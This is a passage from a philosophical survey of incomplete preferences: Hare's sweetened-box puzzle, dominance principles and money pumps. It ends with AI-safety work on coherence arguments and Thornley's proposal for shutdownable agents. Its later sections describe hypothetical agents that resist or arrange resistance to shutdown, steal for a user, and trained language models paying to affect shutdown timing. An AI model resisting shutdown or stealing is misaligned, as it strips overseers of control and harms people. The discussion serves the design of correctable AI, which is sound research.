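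Doody also offers Hare's side a weaker rule, which says that you may take an option if you know that no other option is more valuable *and you have some reason to take it*. This rule preserves much of the connection between reason and value, but it doesn't permit you to take the plain box, since on Hare's view you have no reason to take that box over the other.

Francis and Gustafsson object to Schoenfield's assumption that a state is neutral whenever you prefer neither outcome in it. If such states are neutral, they argue, a single state in which one gamble is better should be enough to make you prefer that gamble, which brings back the circle of three gambles. They conclude that caring about outcomes has to mean caring about what is good in them, such as pay and fulfilment. In their example of the lawyer and the poet, those considerations favour the sweetened option.

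### Pay or Roll

Doody's variant of the two boxes is a harder case for prospectism. You can pay ten cents to take the sweetened box, which leaves you 90 cents of its dollar. Or you can roll a die for free. If it lands on 1, you get the plain box, and otherwise you get the sweetened box with the whole dollar.

| | Heads, die 1 (1/12) | Heads, die 2–6 (5/12) | Tails, die 1 (1/12) | Tails, die 2–6 (5/12) |
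|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $0.90 | A + $0.90 | B + $0.90 | B + $0.90 |
| Roll | B | A + $1 | A | B + $1 |

Either way you have an even chance of each holiday. Paying gives you a sure 90 cents, and rolling gives you a 5/6 chance of a dollar, which is worth about 83 cents if you value small sums in proportion to their size. On every completion, paying is better by about 7 cents, so prospectism forbids rolling.

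But rolling is never worse. If the die lands on 1, you can't rank the two outcomes. There is a 5/6 chance that it lands on anything else, and then rolling gets you the same holiday and ten cents more. That seems to be a reason to roll, so Hare's defenders can't say there is none, as they did about taking the plain box.

They can say that the reason to pay is stronger. Doody answers that under prospectism the fact that you will probably do better by rolling can *never* make a difference. Suppose the fee is changed so that paying leaves you with exactly 83⅓ cents. Rolling has the same prospect as taking the plain box plus a separate 5/6 chance of a dollar, so prospectism treats those two options alike, although only rolling will probably beat paying. Doody thinks that a consideration that can't decide even between otherwise perfectly balanced options isn't a reason at all.

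Prospectists have some reply. With the ten-cent fee, rolling gains you 10 cents with a probability of 5/6 and loses you 90 cents with a probability of 1/6. Weighted by probability, the gain is about 8 cents and the loss is 15 cents. The loss is easy to overlook because it comes with a change of holiday. This reply is convincing if the changes of holiday cancel out across heads and tails, but defenders of state-by-state comparison deny that they do.

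Doody's weaker rule, which lets you roll but makes you take the sweetened box in Hare's game, also has a strange result, because adding a worse extra to the plain box can make it more eligible than adding a better one. Suppose the sweetened box comes with two dollars, and you can add either one dollar or a lottery ticket to the plain box. The ticket has such a tiny chance of winning a million that you would rather have the dollar. If you add the dollar, you must still prefer the sweetened box, because the plain one is never better. If you add the ticket, you needn't prefer the sweetened box, because the plain one is never worse and might be much better.

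### The conflict with transitivity

Doody (2019) argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory that obeys the never-worse principle violates transitivity. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody restates the argument with two buttons. You win the ski holiday on heads if you push the ski button and on tails if you don't. You win the beach holiday on tails if you push the beach button and on heads if you don't.

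| | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Push both | A | B |
| Push only the ski button | A and B | Nothing |
| Push neither | B | A |

Compared with pushing neither button, pushing only the ski button gains you a ski holiday on heads and loses you one on tails. The coin is fair, so you should be indifferent. Compared with pushing both, pushing only the ski button gains you a beach holiday on heads and loses you one on tails, so again you should be indifferent. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between pushing both and pushing neither. If someone adds a dollar to what you win by pushing both, you must prefer pushing both. Pushing both with the added dollar is the same as taking the sweetened box, and pushing neither is the same as taking the plain box.

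The argument assumes that each holiday is worth the same to you whether or not you also get the other. (If two holidays would exhaust you, the argument can use other prizes.) You never have to weigh the ski holiday against the beach holiday, and no step before the last involves a gap within a state. So you can't dismiss the argument for matching the sweetened ski holiday on heads with the plain one on tails, as you might dismiss stochastic dominance.

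Lederman finds a similar problem with two coin tosses for Mira, who values each marble and each matchstick in proportion and is neutral about risk. In the first toss, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, so she should be indifferent between playing and not playing. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. That is an average gain of one marble, so she should prefer playing to not playing. She should therefore prefer the marble toss to the matchstick toss. But the marble toss would leave her with two fewer marbles and four more matchsticks on heads than the matchstick toss would, and with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks on tails. Plausibly, she doesn't prefer the marble toss's result in either case, so by the never-worse principle she may take the matchstick toss.

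The conflict also arises in Pay or Roll. Doody extends the button argument to show that transitivity, with the same kind of premises, requires you to pay there too. This contradicts even the modest principle that if rolling is never worse than paying and probably better, you needn't prefer to pay. He thinks the two most promising responses are to reject this principle or to reject transitivity, and that defenders of the never-worse principle should reject transitivity. Doing so exposes them to money pumps, which he considers more serious than the ones that preference gaps already allow.

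### Negative dominance

Someone who finds this too hard to accept can take the dollar and keep a weaker principle, negative dominance: one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes needn't occur in the same state. Negative dominance lets you prefer the sweetened box because A+ is better than A, and Tarsney and colleagues note that it is compatible with stochastic dominance in general. The intuition behind it, according to Lederman, is that if you don't care about gambling for its own sake, your preference for a gamble should come from a preference for something you might win.

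*Share the Sugar* shows that even this principle causes trouble when a choice affects two people. An artist's life and a banker's life are each good in ways that nobody can rank, and a slightly higher salary for the artist doesn't change that. Write "artist+" for the artist's life with the higher salary. One fair coin decides both lives:

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
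|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Artist | Banker | Artist+ | Banker |
| Second person | Banker | Artist | Artist+ | Banker |

Lottery 2 seems better overall because it gives each person a better prospect, with artist+ in place of artist and the same chance of being a banker. But it produces either two artists or two bankers, while lottery 1 always produces one of each. If you can't rank the two lives, you presumably can't rank two slightly richer artists, or two bankers, against an artist and a banker. So no outcome of lottery 2 is better than any outcome of lottery 1, and by negative dominance lottery 2 isn't better.

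You could deny that what is better for everyone in prospect is better overall. Some egalitarians do, because they care about how equal people's lives turn out to be. But here lottery 2 always gives both people the same life, so a concern for equality is no reason to resist it. Tarsney and colleagues present the conflict mainly as an argument that all lives and outcomes can be ranked. They think the most natural response for anyone who disagrees is to reject negative dominance. That would mean rejecting the never-worse principle too, since that principle implies negative dominance.

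Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves a related result about one person's preferences. If those preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, negative dominance conflicts with the standard axiom of independence. Under that axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which you prefer.

Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance because of a more ordinary case. A new employer offers you either $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts. If you value money and days off in proportion to their amounts, you would presumably prefer the fixed offer to the coin toss, even if you can't rank it against either of the other packages, but negative dominance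 forbids that preference.

Lederman replies that averages leave out how the money and days are packaged. If you gamble, you will never receive the average of $150,000 and 30 days. You will receive one of two lopsided packages, and you don't think either is worse than the fixed offer. This explains why someone might hesitate, but it doesn't show that someone is mistaken to take the fixed offer because it gives $10,000 and five days more than the gamble's average.

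## Series of choices, and artificial agents built with preference gaps

### Trading down, one acceptable step at a time

Preference gaps can also cost you money over a series of choices, even when you can see every prize. Suppose you hold the ski holiday, A. Someone offers to swap it for the beach holiday, B, and since you can't rank the two, you may agree. They then offer to add a dollar to the beach holiday, making it B+, for ten cents, and you gladly pay. If they then offer you A in exchange for B+, you may agree again, since you can't rank those either. You end up with the ski holiday you started with and ten cents less.

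A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to you but together leave you with less than you could have kept for free. Peterson uses one against prospectism. You start with A+, swap it for B, swap B for A, and then pay a small sum to turn A back into A+. Prospectism allows the first two trades because it lets you use a different completion for each, one that favours the beach holiday and one that favours the ski holiday. The last trade follows from a preference you already have. Peterson concludes that we should reject prospectism because it lets you make choices that you know in advance will lead to a loss.

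Prospectism permits these swaps but doesn't require them, which is why Peterson calls the pump "weak". The never-worse principle also permits them, since you never give up a prize you prefer to the one you get. So the pump is a problem for both sides of the dispute about Hare's boxes. In a note, Peterson mentions Nicolas Espinoza's proposal that you should never swap unless the new option is equally good or better. That blocks both pumps at the first trade, but it also means that if someone hands you the ski holiday first, you have to keep it.

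In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) tries to repair prospectism by treating every completion as a ballot. Leaving ties aside, three rankings of A+, A and B fit your preferences. In each ranking, the top option gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none.

| Ranking | A+ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+, then B, then A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A+, then A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A+, then A, then B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
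| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A+ wins the vote, so you aren't allowed to swap it for B, and the money pump never starts. The pump could return if you changed the voting rule between choices or broke ties at random.

This works only by filling the preference gap, because the vote lets a dollar decide between the two holidays, and having a gap means that a dollar isn't enough to decide. The result also depends on which options are listed. B beat A in the first vote only because the list included a sweetened version of A but not of B. If you add B+, six rankings fit your preferences, and A+ and B+ get 14 points each while A and B get 4 each. Kaivanto treats the choice as a problem of inferring preferences you have but don't yet know, and argues that you would more likely than not prefer A+. This argument doesn't apply if you have no preference to infer.

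### Whether capable agents lose their gaps

Money pumps matter to AI researchers because they are used to predict that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. The reasoning is that a capable agent won't keep accepting losses it can foresee, so it will come to have preferences that don't expose it to them. Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have given well-known versions of this argument, called a coherence argument. If the prediction is right, nobody can make an advanced AI system safe by giving it preference gaps, because the gaps won't last.

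Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid the losses by making a plan and sticking to it. In the first money pump, you have four plans:

| Plan | What you end up with |
|---|---|
| Make no trades | A |
| Swap A for B, then stop | B |
| Swap A for B, pay for the dollar, then stop | B and 90 cents |
| Make all three trades | A, less 10 cents |

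You prefer A to A minus ten cents, and you prefer B with 90 cents to B alone. These preferences rule out two plans. You can't rank the other two, so you pick either and follow it through, which avoids the loss without requiring you to decide which holiday you prefer.

Sami Petersen (not the Peterson who attacked prospectism) turned this idea into a formal rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent first sets aside any plan still open to it that it now finds unacceptable. Among the rest, it avoids any plan that was worse than another of them from an earlier point of view. Suppose you have paid for B+ and someone offers you A. You have no preference between them now, but going back to A would complete a plan that was worse than making no trades, so you keep B+. The rule only breaks ties, so it never makes you choose an option over one you prefer. Petersen proves that agents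 who follow it avoid sure losses, including under uncertainty.

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that agents with preference gaps end up with strictly worse results than they could have had. Replying to Petersen, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan at time zero and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen's article had already considered a similar worry, with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, you can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. In his reply to Wentworth, Petersen adds that an agent offered A, A+ and B might pick B, and then pick A+ when offered the same three again, so its first choice doesn't show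 that it preferred B.

Petersen concedes that preference gaps can partly close when the agent gets options it didn't expect. If it has turned down A+ for B and then unexpectedly gets a choice between B and A, it has to keep B, because it could have had something better than A. But he proves that if the agent can rank options within a group but not across groups, at least one option from each group always stays open to an arbitrary choice.

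Petersen seems right that planning ahead needn't remove preference gaps. But Wentworth also worries that an agent with no preference between people pressing its off-switch and not pressing it might pick a plan in which it stops them. It might also make trades across situations, getting the switch pressed where shutdown suits its goals and preventing that where staying on suits them. Petersen agrees that gaps alone don't make an agent safe to switch off, and that Thornley's proposal needs its further conditions.

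None of this settles which of Hare's boxes to take, because his puzzle arises in a single choice, with no trades. An agent that plans ahead has only two plans, one for each box, and still has to decide whether it prefers one gamble to the other. If you take the plain box, you end up with a holiday that you can't rank against the one in the other box, whereas a money pump leaves you with something worse than you could have kept.

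### Gaps between histories of different lengths

Thornley wants to train AI agents that don't resist when people try to shut them down. His POST-Agents Proposal is to give agents "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory's length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. Such an agent may prefer making five paperclips to making four before a shutdown on Tuesday. But it has a preference gap between any trajectory that ends on Tuesday and any that ends on Wednesday.

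If an agent has a preference gap between two histories of different lengths, it still lacks a preference when one more paperclip is added to the longer history. If it were indifferent between them, the extra paperclip would make it prefer the longer history and give it a reason to delay shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

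An agent in the real world chooses between gambles, since it is never certain when people will shut it down. Thornley therefore derives a condition on gambles called Neutrality. It covers pairs of gambles that each give some chance to all the same lengths. If one gamble is at least as good as the other given each length, and better given at least one, the agent reliably chooses it. Roughly, the agent never gives anything up to change the odds of an early or late shutdown.

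Thornley imagines an agent that has come to care only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip now, then has a 0.9 chance of being shut down before it can make more and a 0.1 chance of making two more. If it resists, it spends the first step resisting and makes nothing, but then has a 0.9 chance of making two paperclips.

| | Paperclips in the short history | Paperclips in the long history | Expected paperclips |
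|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. But a neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip given either length. Thornley thinks most real cases are like this, because resisting nearly always takes time or energy that the agent could have used for its goals.

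Prospectism would let the agent do either. If a completion values each history by its number of paperclips, resisting has the higher expected value, 1.8 to 1.2. If it values every short history at two paperclips more than its count, allowing has the higher expected value, 3 to 2. So gaps alone don't give Thornley the result he wants. He gets it by adding the condition that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. You have no preference between the flavours, and the server offers to bias the wheel towards one for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would refuse, whether you are indifferent between the flavours or have gaps.

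Thornley also relies partly on negative dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson reject, to get from preference gaps between histories to preference gaps between gambles. But he is predicting how competent agents will behave, not saying what reason requires, and he thinks people could also train agents directly to have the gaps between gambles.

### What Neutrality implies for the boxes

The length of the history corresponds to the holiday in Hare's game, not to the coin. Comparing "allow" with "resist" is like comparing A+ with A given a short history, and like comparing B+ with B given a long one. Defenders of stochastic dominance also match the prizes in this way, but they require the matched prizes to be equally probable, which Neutrality does not.

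In the die version of Hare's game, the sweetened box has a 1/6 chance of holding the ski holiday and the plain box has a 5/6 chance. Taking the plain box means giving up a dollar to change the odds between two holidays you can't rank, so Thornley's condition about paying for odds requires you to take the sweetened box, however uneven the odds. The condition is stricter than both prospectism, which allows either box when the odds are uneven enough, and the never-worse principle, which allows either at any odds.

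It is probably too strict for a person choosing a holiday, since very uneven odds make the game almost an open choice between B+ and A. The ice cream example has the same weakness. Suppose that on one completion chocolate is worth $10 more to you than vanilla. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from vanilla to chocolate is then worth $2, so prospectism permits you to pay the dollar.

Thornley replies that it would be strange to let the wheel decide on Mondays, when you can choose a flavour, and to bribe the server on Tuesdays, when you can't. A prospectist can say that a preference gap permits both actions without requiring either. Thornley also argues that training will discourage such bribes. If an agent fetching coffee pays the barista to hand over the right-hand cup instead of an identical left-hand one, it wastes its user's money. This argument is persuasive when the user is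 indifferent, as with identical cups, but less so when the user can't rank the outcomes.

### When the agent's choice changes the odds

Another difference from Hare's game is that the paperclip agent's choice changes how long it is likely to run, while nothing you do changes how the coin landed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this kind of agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that either way he would rather have kept his money. Paying his taxes would make jail less likely, so his reasoning fails, as it does in the air-raid shelter case.

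Thornley anticipates the objection with a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather not have paid. But you should pay, because you prefer an intact windscreen and $10 less to a smashed one, and paying makes an intact one more likely. The paperclip agent, by contrast, doesn't prefer a long history with two paperclips to a short history with one, so it isn't overlooking any of its preferences.

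This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but not Thorstad's other complaint, which is about what people lose by using such agents. We often want an agent to keep running because it can do more good that way, and a neutral agent won't give up anything to do so. In Thornley's own example, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, people will almost certainly shut it down before it can earn another $100. Working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but stealing brings in a dollar more whether the agent runs for a short or a long time, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to care about not stealing.

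Neutrality does not settle the choice when one option is better given one length and the other is better given another. If an agent can earn $1 now or invest for $3 later, earning is better given an early shutdown and investing is better given a late one. Thornley therefore proves a stronger condition, Neutrality+, using further assumptions that include transitivity. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ adds up the utilities it expects given each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. If it values every dollar equally, earning totals 1 + 1 = 2 and investing totals 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It behaves like someone who is certain they cannot change their chance of dying at any moment.

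Given Neutrality+, the coherence argument alone needn't defeat the proposal, even if Wentworth and Lorell are right that capable agents end up acting as if their preferences were complete. Neutrality+ leaves no gaps between gambles that give some chance to all the same lengths, and Thornley thinks a competent agent will only ever face such gambles, because it never completely rules out any length. If so, the agent has complete preferences over the choices it actually faces. Its gaps still matter because they led it to ignore the odds of shutdown.

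But neutral agents violate the axiom of independence, which exposes them to other money pumps. They can also have a reason to arrange resistance to shutdown in advance. Suppose an agent will make $2 whatever happens. It has a 0.4 chance of an early shutdown, a 0.5 chance of a late shutdown with no further income, and a 0.1 chance of a late shutdown with another $3. It could build a robot that resists shutdown, which would lower the chance of an early shutdown to 0.1 and raise the chance of a late shutdown with another $3 to 0.4. Given an early shutdown, the agent makes $2 either way. Given a late one, its average income rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, because a larger share of late shutdowns now come with the extra $3. If the robot is free, Neutrality requires the agent to build it.

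This is close to the trading across situations that worried Wentworth. Thornley replies that the agent would have to bind itself in advance, which uses up resources, and that Neutrality+ rules out the robot if it uses up enough of them. This assurance is weaker than the one in the paperclip example, where any loss at all was enough to stop the agent resisting.

Researchers have begun to train agents in this way, by rewarding them less for repeating a history length and hiding from them which lengths they chose before. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, found that simple agents in small grid worlds learned to choose at random whether to delay shutdown, and then to collect coins effectively in the time they had. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, got similar results in unfamiliar grids and with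 language models. They also tested whether the language models would pay to influence when shutdown happened, which a fully neutral agent would never do. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model.
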